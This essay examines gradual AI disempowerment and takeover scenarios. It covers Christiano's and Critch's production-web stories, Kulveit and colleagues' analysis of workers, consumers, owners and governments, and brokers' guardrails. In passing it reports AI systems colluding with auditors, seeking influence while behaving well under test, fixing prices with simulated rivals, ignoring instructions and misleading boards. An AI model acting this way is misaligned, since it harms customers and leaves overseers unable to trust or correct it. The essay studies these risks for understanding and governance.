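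Oikonomou, Pierri and Timmer (2023), in *IT Shields*, used data on nearly 3 million American workplaces and found that unemployment rose less during the pandemic in areas where firms had adopted more information technology beforehand. This supports the general claim that technology helps firms through a shock. But much of the benefit probably came from letting people work at home, so the finding is weak evidence on whether software reroutes goods better than people do.

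The model by Elliott and colleagues suggests that rerouting could be valuable. When every firm in the example has two possible suppliers for each input, the deep network collapses if links work less than about 84 per cent of the time. If software gives every firm a third possible supplier, that threshold falls to about 65 per cent. A buyer with a telephone might need days to find the third supplier and agree terms, while software connected to all three could switch within minutes.

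The extra supplier helps only if it can fail independently of the other two. Three wholesalers that rent the same ordering software may all stop on the same morning. A manager who trusts the software to find another supplier also has a good reason to keep less pasta in stock, which may offset the benefit of the extra supplier.

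## How competition could spread delegation across an economy

When a distributor's suppliers close their telephone order desks, the distributor can't go back to ordering by hand, however many buyers it employs. Several writers on AI risk argue that competition could put a whole economy in this position, even if most people in it would rather keep more control. Their scenarios are thought experiments, and some end in human extinction. But they begin with managers handing their work to software, so the early steps can be compared with what companies have done.

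### The argument in five premises

1. Firms that delegate operational decisions are faster or cheaper than firms that don't. Amazon's retail buying supports this, because people could hardly have placed orders for 20 million products at a cost the company would accept. For firms that AI agents run from top to bottom, it's still a guess. The agent-run shop and café both struggled, and only a minority of respondents in McKinsey's survey credited AI with raising earnings.

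2. Those firms grow at the expense of the others. A lower cost doesn't guarantee this, since a firm may lose its advantage when rivals buy the same software. The German petrol stations are slightly awkward for the argument. Where two stations competed, margins rose if both adopted pricing software but not if only one did.

3. Their suppliers and customers automate to keep up. Amazon's suppliers did have to start using a portal instead of calling a vendor manager, though a person at the supplier could still decide what to offer. *Why We Might Freely Relinquish Our Autonomy to AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a study in which making one's own decisions became much more costly as more people followed an AI's advice. This is a second-hand account about individuals, so it says little about firms.

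4. Automated firms trade more and more with one another. Something like this happened briefly during the Flash Crash, when high-frequency traders kept reselling contracts to one another. It's conjecture that a lasting network of this kind could form in steel, food or transport.

5. People can no longer follow what these firms do, or stop them. Single firms have had both problems. Knight's engineers couldn't work out in time what their router was doing, and Jaguar Land Rover couldn't build cars without its systems. For a whole economy the premise is conjecture, and some of the evidence points the other way. Zillow's managers closed their home-buying business once they stopped trusting its forecasts.

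Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, explained the reasoning behind the last premise in a 2021 interview with the podcast AXRP. He imagined that people had handed their work to 100 billion AI workers, which together were far more powerful than people. People would have no other way to get the work done, and nearly everyone "doing anything in the world" would be an AI system with a reason to oppose going back.

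Each premise relies on the earlier ones, so modest doubts add up. Someone who is 80 per cent confident in each premise, assuming the earlier ones hold, should be only about 33 per cent confident that all five hold.

### The ascended economy

Scott Alexander's *Ascended Economy?* (2016) begins with a company that makes batteries for electric cars. Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, points out how many human purposes the company serves. The inventor hopes to improve people's lives, the workers support their families, the chief executive wants a yacht and the shareholders are saving for retirement. Eventually a mother buys a car to take her child to football practice.

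The company then replaces the inventor with a design algorithm, the workers with robots and the chief executive with business software. Each change raises profits. An algorithm-run investment fund becomes the owner, and the batteries go into lorries that carry raw materials to other automated companies. If this happened everywhere, the economy could keep building mines, roads and factories, and its growth figures would look healthy, but hardly any of this activity would serve people.

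Alexander raises a good objection to his own story. The first companies had to sell to people, and later ones could sell to those companies, so every company should ultimately serve someone who wants something. He also thinks, less confidently, that people should remain the final owners, because the money in the investment funds must originally have come from them.

A loop of companies that buy only from one another would escape this objection. Alexander imagines one company that turns steel into mining robots and another that uses the robots to produce steel. Suppose each robot takes ten tonnes of steel to build and yields 12 before it wears out. A hundred robots then produce enough steel for 120, so the loop grows by 20 per cent each generation without a human customer. If each robot yields only nine tonnes, the loop shrinks and eventually stops. The two booksellers' runaway prices followed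 the same rule, and Alexander mentions them as a real loop that formed by accident. A lasting loop in physical goods would also need electricity, land, spare parts and much else, so it seems unlikely to form by accident. Alexander says he doesn't know enough to judge how likely it is.

He also worries about long supply chains. If a hundred companies stand between a mine and a shopper, and each slightly misjudges what the next one needs, the mine may end up doing work that is of no use to the shopper. If 99 per cent of the effort at each stage serves the next stage's real needs, only about 37 per cent serves the shopper's needs after a hundred stages. But this assumes that nobody corrects the errors, and a company that makes unwanted goods usually loses customers.

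Alexander didn't expect any of this to happen, because he thought superintelligent AI would probably emerge suddenly from a laboratory before an economy could form around it. He also acknowledged that governments might give every citizen shares in the automated companies, which he thought would be a very good outcome, at least for a while.

### Getting what you measure

Companies could gradually stop doing what people want even if people still owned them and bought their goods. Christiano's *What Failure Looks Like* (2019) points out that trial and error can improve only what someone measures. Software can learn to reduce reported crimes by trying different policies and keeping those that work, but it may learn to suppress complaints instead of preventing crime. Christiano expects companies to pursue profit in a similar way, at first by pleasing customers and eventually by manipulating them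 and capturing regulators.

Seymour Cash, the AI chief executive in Project Vend, is a mild example. Discounts fell under Cash, but refunds rose. The shop was small enough for Anthropic to check the refunds too.

Christiano thinks people would keep up for a while by improving their measures and banning the worst abuses. As the economy became more complicated, they would need automated systems to do this, and those systems would have measures of their own. A country that tried to slow down would fall behind economically and militarily. Meanwhile, most people might be getting richer, so they could reasonably disagree about whether anything was wrong.

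The essay's second half describes a more sudden failure. Training might produce AI systems that seek influence for its own sake. They would behave well as long as good behaviour earned them more responsibility, so ordinary testing wouldn't reveal them. Then a war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack might disrupt many systems at once, and the influence-seeking ones would have less reason to cooperate. People who depended on these systems might be unable to recover. Christiano says he doesn't know how often training would produce such systems. He also says that if people are good at stopping small failures, they may never see a medium-sized one that could warn them.

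*Another (Outer) Alignment Failure Story* (2021), also by Christiano, describes a world in which machine learning runs factories, warehouses and shipping, and people judge it only by its results. When a factory colludes with its auditors to inflate a quarterly report, its owners start penalising systems for figures that later need correction. They also add sensors and audit the auditors. These repairs work for a long time, but machines build and maintain the new safeguards too. Eventually, people can find out whether a factory makes household goods or weapons only by asking another AI system.

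For much of this story, people could still shut the factories down and let experts study them, but they don't because a country that did so alone would become militarily irrelevant. Christiano says the story is worse than he expects, although in it society handles AI more competently than he expects. He thinks it would be much less frightening if the changes took decades instead of about three years, because people would have more time to solve the problems.

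In his talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano agreed with an audience member that people have a better chance of understanding AI systems if there are fewer of them and more human labour goes into each deployment. Firms that adopt AI to save labour are moving in the opposite direction.

### The production web

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), by the AI researcher Andrew Critch, describes in detail how automated companies might come to depend mainly on one another. In his story, technology companies sell software that helps managers run their firms. The managers find that the software can direct their staff without them. Firms that use it negotiate faster and make more deals, so their rivals have to adopt it too.

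Highly automated companies in materials, construction, property and utilities begin to trade mostly with one another. New manufacturers use robots to build almost anything these companies need. Together they form a production web, a set of companies that can operate without input from any company outside it. They still employ people at first, but within a few years software and robots replace nearly all the workers, who leave with generous retirement packages.

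Each company roughly aims to maximise production in its own industry, but its exact goals lie in software that nobody can read. Customers get plentiful, cheap goods, which makes it hard to bring a legal case against the companies, because cases under American competition law depend mainly on showing harm to consumers. The companies switch to digital currencies because banks are too slow, so regulators lose the payment records they would have used to follow the trade. By the time people are sure that the companies are working against humanity's long-term interests, people depend on the companies for basic needs and can't shut them down. The companies eventually use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and oxygen, and humanity dies out.

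Critch then changes the details and gets the same result each time. In one version, software replaces engineers before managers. In another, banks automate and keep up with the companies, and governments demand regular reports on what the companies spend money on and why. Some countries set looser rules to attract business and their economies boom, so stricter countries either relax their rules or lose importance.

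### Why correcting one firm might not be enough

Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, which tends to reach the same result whoever carries out each step. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because if someone distracts one walker, the others carry on and she catches up. It is agent-agnostic because different people can take the lead without changing where the group ends up. Someone who wants to keep one friend away from the restaurant may find it easier to persuade the whole group to go elsewhere.

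In the production web, competition pushes companies to keep replacing people with AI. Suppose a regulator closes the largest automated wholesaler. Its customers will probably move to the next-cheapest one, which is likely to be automated too. If a company's AI system instead refuses to remove people from decisions, the company slows down and loses contracts to competitors. Either change may prevent a particular harm, but companies still gain from replacing people.

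Critch therefore proposes two kinds of remedy and thinks both are probably necessary. Developers can give AI systems a strong preference against pushing people aside. Societies can reduce the pressure to produce, or they can create ways for companies to cooperate. He admits that nobody has worked out how much competitive pressure is tolerable. He also thinks some of these processes are useful, such as competition among private regulators to find better ways of controlling AI.

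Customers matter more in a real market than the restaurant example might suggest. The walkers in that example have already agreed where to go, but companies feel pressure to automate only while customers, investors or governments reward the speed and low prices that automation brings.

### How fast automated firms could take over

A simple model shows how much depends on the size of that reward. Let s be the delegating firms' share of a market, and suppose their sales grow by a factor of 1 + a each year relative to everyone else's. The ratio of their sales to everyone else's, s/(1 − s), grows by the same factor. If they start with 1 per cent of the market, the ratio is 1/99, and it reaches 1 when they have half. This takes

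t = ln 99 / ln(1 + a) years.

It takes about 48 years with a 10 per cent advantage and about 11 years with a 50 per cent advantage. With the smaller advantage, firms that delegate would have only 6 per cent of the market after 20 years, and few people would notice a trend. With the larger one, they would have 7 per cent after five years and 82 per cent after 15. Critch doesn't estimate the advantage, so his story is consistent with either speed.

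The model assumes that the advantage never changes and that no firm switches from one group to the other. The table shows what happens when those assumptions fail, again starting from 1 per cent. All the figures are invented.

| Assumption | Time until delegating firms have half the market |
|---|---|
| A steady 10% advantage | 48 years |
| A steady 50% advantage | 11 years |
| A 50% advantage that halves every year | Never; their share stops at about 2.4% |
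| A 10% advantage, but 5% of delegating firms collapse each year | 104 years |
| Regulation cuts a 10% advantage to 2% | 232 years |
| A 10% advantage, but 30% of the market buys only from human-run firms | 54 years; their share never passes 70% |
| No advantage, but 10% of the remaining firms start delegating each year | 6.5 years |

Whether a shrinking advantage counts against this argument depends on why it shrinks. If the software turns out to be less useful than it seemed, delegation stalls. But if the advantage disappears because rivals have copied it, delegation has spread faster than it would have through growth alone, as the last row of the table shows. Firms can therefore keep delegating more without any of them becoming more profitable than its rivals. That would fit the McKinsey surveys, in which large organisations' use of agents rose while the share of respondents reporting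 higher earnings barely moved, though many projects may not have had time to pay off when the surveys were taken.

Failures could cancel or delay the gains from delegation. A 10 per cent annual advantage disappears if one delegating firm in 11 collapses each year. A fault in shared software could also hit many delegating firms at once. If it halved their sales relative to other firms, they would take about seven years to recover with a 10 per cent advantage, but less than two years with a 50 per cent advantage.

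Buyers' preference for human service may leave fewer decisions to humans than the table implies. Customers who insist on a human barista, like those at the Stockholm café, may not care or even know that an AI agent ordered the milk.

A reader who reviewed Critch's post praised it but doubted that markets are so efficient, since large companies can survive for a long time without adopting the cheapest method, and customers may object to that method. The reviewer thought more detailed scenarios could probably address most of these doubts.

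### The dispute between Critch and Christiano

In the comments under Critch's post, Christiano asked why the companies' shareholders do so badly in the story. If each company's AI system is aligned, meaning that it tries to do what its owners want, it will still automate and trade with other automated companies. But it should also hand over the profits when the shareholders ask for them, warn the board if things are going wrong, and, if food or oxygen is running out, work as hard to secure them as it does to build factories. Christiano concluded that the systems in the story must be misaligned, and that better alignment would largely prevent the disaster.

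Critch replied that alignment comes in degrees and that boards might give it up gradually. At first the automated chief executive regularly checks its plans with the board. These meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the system to act without them. The system may warn the directors that its decisions will match their wishes less closely, but they accept this because their competitors are doing the same. In what Critch called a failure of bargaining, every board wishes the others would stop, but they never reach an agreement, partly because competition law makes it difficult.

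Christiano answered that a system which keeps the board happy with each decision while drifting from what the board really wants is a standard example of misalignment. He also thought that protecting human interests would cost too little to decide who wins. He estimated that an investor who saves 95 per cent of her income when the average is 99 per cent would lose about half her share of the world's wealth by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold. Critch agreed that the long-run cost is tiny but worried more about the early years, when firms that ignored human values might get ahead and others might copy or invest in them.

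In a simple example, two delivery companies use AI systems to plan their operations, and each board can review its system's plans every week. If both boards do the reviews, each company earns 100. If only one board skips them, its company earns 110 and the other earns 80. If both skip them, mistakes go uncorrected and each company earns 90. Each company earns more by skipping the reviews whatever the other does, so both skip them and earn 90 instead of 100. More obedient software wouldn't change this, because the boards chose to skip the reviews. To keep the reviews, they need an agreement that each can trust the other to honor, or a law that requires both to hold them.

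The agreement would achieve little unless the software gave the boards accurate reports. If the reports were false, the directors would meet every week and approve plans they had no way of judging.

Christiano thinks work on aligning individual systems is the easiest way to make progress. Critch expects technology companies to pay for much of that work anyway, because they want products that follow instructions, so he would direct additional researchers to bargaining and joint governance. Other commenters replied that aligned systems could help negotiate the agreements Critch wants. One argued that a few powerful governments could force a slowdown if truthful AI advisers warned them of disaster.

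The businesses described earlier provide some support for both views. Claudius repeatedly failed to do what its owners wanted, and Replit's agent ignored a direct instruction, which fits Christiano's diagnosis. But Claude Opus 4.6 was pursuing the goal Andon Labs had given it when it arranged common prices with its simulated competitors, which shows that an AI system can serve its owner well and still harm people who have no say in what it does, in this case its customers.

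### Later versions of the argument

In 2025 other researchers extended the argument from companies to culture and government, calling it gradual disempowerment. Richard Ngo's *Economic Efficiency Often Undermines Sociopolitical Autonomy* (2026) makes a related case that doesn't depend on AI systems having bad goals. Ngo uses "autonomy" to mean, roughly, the ability of a person, community or nation to survive and carry out its plans even when others act against it. He argues that the short-term benefits of efficiency are easy to measure, while the long-term benefits of autonomy are hard to capture in economic models. The distributor with two remaining buyers and a day's stock of pasta fits his description. Its lower costs appear in the accounts every quarter, but its loss of autonomy becomes visible only when the software stops or a supplier refuses to deal.

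*All Watched Over* (2026), an essay on the blog Windows on Theory, accepts that AI systems will become far more intelligent than people and warns that power could become concentrated by default. But it argues that more capable AI does not determine the social or economic outcome, because people, institutions and legislators can still choose how to trade efficiency against safety and individual autonomy.

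But Critch's version with the automated banks suggests that a country choosing more autonomy may lose business to one that chooses less. How much this matters depends on how quickly it happens. If the two economies start at the same size and the rival's grows 2 per cent a year relative to the cautious country's, it will be twice as large in about 35 years. At 20 per cent, it takes less than four.

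## Whether workers, consumers, owners and governments would keep control

The cautious country would still have ways to steer its companies. Its workers could strike, consumers could buy elsewhere, shareholders could replace a board, and the government could tax, regulate or seize a company. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that AI could weaken all of these forms of influence together, even if no AI system tries to take power.

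### Why economies serve people

Someone in a rich country can reliably buy a coffee because farmers, lorry drivers and baristas want her money, and she has money because somebody wants her work. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of GDP, and payments for labour have stayed near 60 per cent for over a century. So the economy is still mainly people producing things for other people.

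Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two ways in which people keep economies and governments serving their interests. People exert influence deliberately when they vote, strike or boycott a company, and they also have influence because they are needed. A government that wants tax revenue and soldiers has to keep its citizens reasonably healthy, educated and willing to cooperate, whatever it thinks of them. This second kind of influence may matter more, and it is easy to overlook because no society has ever gone without it. If AI does the work, people lose this influence, and their strikes and boycotts become less effective too.

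In relative disempowerment, the milder outcome, people grow richer while their share of influence shrinks. Suppose an economy produces 100 units, of which people consume 70. It then grows to 1,000 units, and people's consumption doubles to 140. The share of production that serves other purposes has risen from 30 to 86 per cent. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to get food or housing in an economy that looks wealthy.

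*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats disempowerment as permanent only if people have also lost every realistic way to regain their influence. By that standard, a society can depend heavily on AI without having permanently lost control.

### Workers

Workers' bargaining power depends on how much of the business stops when they strike. Suppose a delivery company has 100 drivers who carry 10,000 parcels a day. If they all strike, no parcels are delivered. If the company then automates 90 of its vans, a strike by the ten remaining drivers delays only 1,000 parcels a day, and the company can probably outlast it.

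Automation also removes people who might refuse to do something harmful. Companies in an industry that most people would be ashamed to work in could use AI instead. The San Francisco clerk who sometimes ignored Luna's requests provided a very small check of this kind, and automating the job would remove it.

The usual objection is that human work becomes more valuable as it becomes scarcer. If the company's last ten employees load every van, including the driverless ones, they can stop all 10,000 parcels by striking, which gives them more power than any ten drivers had before.

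How long workers keep their leverage depends on whether machines can learn physical tasks such as loading vans. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) models an economy in which AI can do all economically valuable work. It separates "bottleneck" work, which is essential for growth, from "supplementary" work, which is not. In the model, firms automate all the bottleneck work as computing power expands. People may keep some of the supplementary work, perhaps as musicians or priests, but the economy would keep growing even if they went on strike.

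In Restrepo's model, wages settle at the cost of the computing resources needed to do the same work, and labour's share of GDP falls towards zero, though wages themselves need not fall. If output grows from 100 to 10,000 while total wages double from 60 to 120, labour's share drops from 60 per cent to 1.2 per cent. Workers could then live well but have very little bargaining power.

Other economists doubt that labour's share of income will collapse. Trelysa Long's *AI Is Not Going to Reduce Labor's Share of Income* (2026), published by the think tank ITIF, calls the concern overstated and advises governments not to redesign their taxes around it. The American labour share stayed stable through electrification and computing, which is good evidence for her view. Kulveit and colleagues counter that earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people to move into more complex ones, whereas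 AI may be able to do those too, in which case the historical record would no longer be reassuring.

People could also lose influence before they lose their jobs. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models, points out that workers will probably compete with teams of people and AI before they compete with AI alone. If a consultant signs whatever her AI assistant drafts, and her firm wins business because she is fast, the work may reflect her values less and less while employment figures stay the same.

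### Consumers

People's spending directs production as long as they have money and choose what to spend it on. Kulveit and colleagues think AI could undermine both conditions.

Without wages, people would live on investments or state payments, and many have no investments. The researcher Tom Davidson objects, in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, that the income would instead go to the people who own the machines, so people would still account for nearly all demand, including demand for films, news and other culture.

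This is a good answer to the claim that production would stop serving anyone, but it doesn't help most consumers. If 100 families each spend 10 on food, farmers receive 1,000. If one family has the whole 1,000 instead, it won't buy 100 dinners. It may buy a yacht or, more likely, reinvest most of the money in more machines.

Human demand could matter least in decisions about reinvestment. *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) describes a possible late stage in which autonomous AI systems produce most economic value and use a growing share of resources for purposes other than human consumption. Critch's production web is one example of such an economy. Both are scenarios, and Korinek and Lockwood note that people may still want some goods and services made by other people.

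Rich AI firms could also outbid households for land and energy. Suppose a household has an income of 100 and spends 40 on housing, heating and food. Its income rises to 150, but competition from data centres and automated factories triples the price of these basics to 120. The household then has 30 left for everything else, down from 60. If the basics rose to five times their old price, the household couldn't afford them, even if films and games had become almost free.

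The other condition is choice. Suppose households let agents buy their coffee, and the agents compare prices and delivery times but not taste. Roasters will start competing on price and speed, and the coffee will get worse until someone complains, whereas people who bought their own coffee would have switched brands.

A better agent could give someone buying coffee more influence than they have now, because it could compare a hundred roasters and check how each one treats its farmers. In a discussion of *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, an essay by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, a commenter compares an AI that obeys its user to prosthetic legs rather than a sedan chair. Much depends on whether ordinary people get agents that work for them or for a shop.

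AI agents and AI-made media could also change what people want. Davidson expects imitation to offer some protection, since people who fall for harmful products will visibly do badly and others will copy those who do well. This has worked slowly at best with cigarettes and gambling. Kulveit and colleagues add that culture shapes preferences as well as reflecting them, so a company that supplies most of what people watch can influence the demand that is supposed to constrain it.

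### Owners

If wages disappear, ownership becomes the main source of income. Davidson thinks people would keep ownership by default. If AI systems earn no wages, all the income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. Even if AI systems earned wages, firms could copy the systems so easily that competition would push those wages down to the cost of running them. Governments could also tax the wages at more than 50 per cent.

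Davidson's case depends on AI systems not owning much property. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that some may effectively own themselves. Davidson sees no competitive pressure in that direction, because an owner can let her systems make money unsupervised and still keep the proceeds. In a LessWrong discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment*, a critic listed several assumptions that would protect people. One of the paper's authors replied that they thought the assumption about AI rights mattered most and would start to break down first, but that serious disempowerment was possible even if none of the assumptions fully failed.

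Shareholders who can't follow what a company does also have little real authority over it, despite their formal authority. Davidson's answer, much like Christiano's to Critch, is that AI systems that obey their owners would warn them if something was going wrong.

A truthful warning would help an owner with a controlling stake, provided she wanted to know. It would do much less for someone whose pension fund holds a ten-thousandth of the company, because she might be unable to do anything about it except sell.

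Ownership can also lose its value as the economy changes. Kulveit and colleagues cite the writer Beren Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, which began the industrial revolution rich and powerful but lost ground to entrepreneurs. An aristocrat with a superhuman financial adviser might have bought railway shares in time. But many people today can't buy the most important assets, because fast-growing AI companies have often stayed private. The economist Philip Trammell argues in Forethought's *Will Automation Cause Runaway Inequality?* that this is already concentrating wealth.

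Labour and capital have so far complemented each other, which has limited how far the rich could pull ahead by saving. *Capital in the 22nd Century* gives the example of hammers, which lose value when there aren't enough hands to use them. Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) expect that if machines can use the hammers too, this limit will disappear and inequality among owners will keep growing.

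Suppose two families each own $1 million that earns 10 per cent a year. One reinvests 90 per cent of its return and the other reinvests 50 per cent. After 50 years the first has about $74 million and the second about $11 million. A third family that started with no capital and can no longer earn a wage has nothing to reinvest.

The economist Brian Albrecht disputes the forecast that labour's share will reach zero and the claim that a global tax on capital is essentially the only remedy. In Economic Forces' *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), he says such arguments mix up separate questions, including how fast equipment wears out and who ends up paying a tax. In the example, the second family's fortune would shrink if the machines lost 6 per cent of their value each year and the 10 per cent return didn't already allow for it.

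### Governments

A government could correct much of this if it could still raise money, but most countries tax work more heavily than profit. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) puts the tax on work at about a third of what a worker costs. When an AI agent does the same job, the value becomes profit, which is taxed much less and can be held abroad.

*AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026) expresses the problem in a budget equation. If labour's share of the economy is s, and the tax rates on labour and capital are τL and τK, these two taxes bring in

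τL × s + τK × (1 − s)

of everything the economy produces. With rates of 33 and 15 per cent, chosen for illustration, and a labour share of 60 per cent, that is 25.8 per cent. If labour's share falls to 40 per cent, it is 22.2 per cent. The government still collects more money than before if the economy has grown by more than about 16 per cent. But growth closes the gap only if spending on public services rises more slowly than the economy, which is hard when people want more nurses and teachers as they get richer.

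Economists have workable suggestions for replacing the lost revenue. Korinek and Lockwood would first shift taxes from work to consumption, because consumption taxes also reach people who live on profits. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) also favours consumption taxes, unless AI absorbs a lot of output for purposes other than human consumption. Governments would then have to tax AI capital directly. Korinek and Lockwood compare this to deciding how much of a growing forest to cut each year. In a simple version of their model, the best tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, around 4 per cent. At that rate, a country with $10 trillion of AI capital would collect $400 billion a year and let the rest grow.

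Whether governments would spend the money on their citizens is a harder question. Kulveit and colleagues compare future governments to "rentier states," which get their revenue from oil or similar sources and so depend less on their people. If a government gets 80 per cent of its revenue from its citizens' work and spending, a policy that makes them 10 per cent less productive costs it about 8 per cent of its revenue. If only 10 per cent comes from citizens, the same policy costs it 1 per cent.

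*Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) uses this comparison to argue for taxing AI use soon, while governments still have a reason to care. It overstates the case by claiming that most people in Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, though both countries are fairly rich. Norway has a lot of oil and remains a democracy, probably in part because it was one before it found the oil. The comparison therefore suggests that the source of a government's money matters, but that strong institutions can offset its effects.

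Governments depend on people for force as well as money. Soldiers and police officers can refuse orders, and even a dictator needs enough of them to obey. Kulveit and colleagues fear that automated surveillance and weapons would end this dependence and make revolt hopeless.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026), a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, criticises the paper for describing a society that slides towards disaster without meaningful opposition. As evidence that people do resist, he points to the Luddites, who broke textile machines in 1811 and 1812, and to the Hollywood writers who struck in 2023 and demanded rules on AI. Many of the workers now under threat are skilled professionals who may be better at organising than weavers were. Jedlička concedes, though, that the Luddites' direct impact was often short-lived.

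He also doubts that AI would spread in the same way everywhere. The European Union has stronger protections for workers than the United States, and the Chinese Communist Party tightly controls China's companies. These differences make a uniform worldwide loss of control less likely, though Chinese citizens might still lose control even if the party kept it.

Legal orders still work on AI companies today. One made Anthropic withdraw Fable 5, though hardly anyone relied on that model yet. Closing the automated firms that supply a country's food would be far more disruptive. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) warns that essential infrastructure could become impossible to separate from AI without risking collapse. A government in that position would still have the legal power to seize a company, but it would have good reasons never to do so.

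Some critics answer that people don't have much control to lose. Kulveit and colleagues themselves cite Leggett, who argued in 2021 that corporations already pursue returns at the expense of human welfare wherever the law is weak. Davidson goes further and says that people are selfish and often incompetent, so handing decisions to well-aligned AI could give them more effective control over what happens to them, and refusing to do so could be a grave mistake.

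Kulveit and colleagues argue that even unjust institutions have needed people, which limits how badly they can treat people for long. A regime that starves its workers and soldiers eventually collapses, but one that had automated those jobs might survive while its people starved. Davidson's hope is compatible with this argument, but it requires AI systems that serve the public, because systems that faithfully served a neglectful ministry would make its neglect more efficient.

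### How a loss in one channel spreads

People who lose influence in one area would normally use their influence in another to get it back. For example, workers who lost their wages could vote for higher taxes on profits. Kulveit and colleagues think this may fail because harmful influence passes between economies, states and cultures as easily as helpful influence does. The tobacco industry spent decades using its profits to shape laws and public attitudes.

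A policy that solves one problem can also create another. If a government taxes AI firms and pays every citizen an income, it solves the problem of lost wages, but citizens who used to fund the state now depend on it, and the state can threaten to cut them off. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a proposal by Bearer-Friend and Polcz to have AI firms pay tax in shares, so that the public would own part of them. That would spread ownership more widely, but someone in government would probably cast the votes attached to the shares.

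Jedlička's main complaint is that the paper includes only feedback that makes things worse. A little arithmetic shows how much this matters. Put people's total influence at 100 points, and suppose each point they lose costs them a further k points elsewhere. A first loss of 10 points then grows to

10/(1 − k).

If k is 0.5, the total loss is 20 points, and if it is 0.9, people lose all 100. If losing influence provokes people to win some of it back, k is negative, and at −0.5 the total loss is under 7 points. Nobody has measured k, and it could easily differ between countries or change sign after a scandal. Kulveit and colleagues give good reasons to think k could be positive, but their reasons don't show how large it is.

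### Control by a few or by nobody

The objections about ownership and law are stronger against the claim that everyone would lose control than against the claim that most people would. The table separates the two outcomes.

| Channel | A few people keep control | Nobody keeps control |
|---|---|---|
| Workers | Most people have no work to withhold | Most people have no work to withhold |
| Consumers | Production follows the wishes of the rich | Production follows what automated firms order from one another |
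| Owners | Large owners can redirect a firm or take out its profits | Owners approve plans they can neither judge nor change |
| Governments | Leaders can order a tax or a seizure and see it happen | Leaders sign what their systems draft and can't enforce anything else |

Some measures of lost influence don't take into account who owns the AI. *Artificial General Intelligence and the End of Human Employment* (2025) defines human economic power as people's share of labour income, counting AI's work as labour. That share falls to zero once AI does all the work, whether one person owns the machines or every citizen owns an equal part.

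Davidson thinks the much more likely outcome is that a few people keep control. He guesses that all humans losing control, even with AI systems that reliably do what people want, is ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from AI systems that don't. Perhaps a few dozen people run the leading countries and AI companies. They could ask truthful AI advisers where events were heading, and so few people should be able to reach an agreement. He describes his notes as very rough, but how such people would lose power is a good question, and the paper contains little about it.

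Defenders of the paper sometimes answer with the example of the British king, whose office has kept its titles for centuries after losing its power. The government collects taxes in his name, but he can't spend them as he likes. English kings noticed they were losing that power, however. Charles I fought a civil war over it and Parliament had him beheaded, which looks more like a takeover than a gradual drift.

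Davidson also tried to build the most convincing version of the scenario, and found it more persuasive than he had expected. He imagines about 20 leading AI companies in several rival blocs, and hundreds of smaller firms adapting their models. People who let AI systems pursue their own aims some of the time get ahead of those who don't. They then adopt beliefs that justify this, such as that the distant future doesn't matter, and they buy AI systems that play down the danger. Nobody needs to be deceived against their will, because most people would rather not hear the warning. More cautious people keep some wealth, but they are a shrinking minority.

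He is somewhat reassured that the loss of influence would be gradual. Unlike a coup, it would give people time to study the problem and respond, with AI to help them. Mowshowitz is more pessimistic. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, he endorses the paper's argument and says he knows of no good solution.

The change may be sudden in some industries. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) shows in a theoretical model that firms replace people steadily if mixed teams of people and machines work best. If firms do better with only people or only machines, human-run firms can disappear all at once. Suppose a human-run firm makes a product for $100, while a machine-run firm needs $130 and cuts its cost by $10 a year. The human-run firm keeps all its customers until the costs are equal after three years, and in the fourth year the machine-run firm is cheaper. Real firms have contracts and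 loyal customers that would slow the switch, but a government watching only employment figures would have seen no sign of it for three years.

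## Controls that limit or reverse delegated decisions

A manager who learns of a bad order only when the lorry arrives has few options left, so she does better with controls she set up in advance. Finance has the most developed controls, because trading firms handed decisions to fast software decades ago and some suffered large, public losses.

### Limits before the system acts

A guardrail is a fixed limit on what a system may do, such as a budget or a maximum order size. It works even if nobody knows why a decision is wrong. A cap of 200 lasagnes per shop stops an order for 1,090 whether the cause is a typing mistake, a corrupted forecast or a language model's error. In the Beer Game experiments, a budget reduced the cost of one model's worst run by 45 per cent.

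American brokers have had to use such limits since 2011. Before that, some let customers send orders straight to an exchange under the broker's name without any checks, known as naked access. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), which introduced the Market Access Rule, cites an estimate that naked access made up 38 per cent of daily trading in US shares. It also gives the example of a faulty program that sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If nobody noticed for two minutes, the orders would total $720 million.

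Each of those orders is worth only $6,000, so a cap on single orders might stop none of them. The rule therefore also requires a limit on the total value of orders. A $2 million limit would stop the program after 333 orders, which would take a third of a second. Brokers must also block orders that look like duplicates. With few exceptions, they must control the limits themselves instead of relying on a customer's assurances.

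The SEC put the initial cost at about $114 million for 1,375 brokers, or $83,000 each, though some commenters on the draft expected $500,000 a year or more. The checks also slow every order slightly. A delay of a thousandth of a second makes no difference when ordering food, but it can matter to trading firms whose programs depend on speed. One commenter said the delay would ruin some small firms of this kind, and the SEC accepted that some might have to trade less.

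Limits fail when they are too high or aren't connected to the system, as happened at Knight Capital a year after the rule took effect. Guidance from FINRA, the brokerage industry's own regulator, titled *Market Access Rule*, lists less dramatic failures. Some firms had no procedure for reversing temporary increases in a limit. Others relied on separate systems without checking the total, so a customer with a $10 million limit on each of four connections might be able to trade $40 million. FINRA also found firms that exempted certain types of order from the checks.

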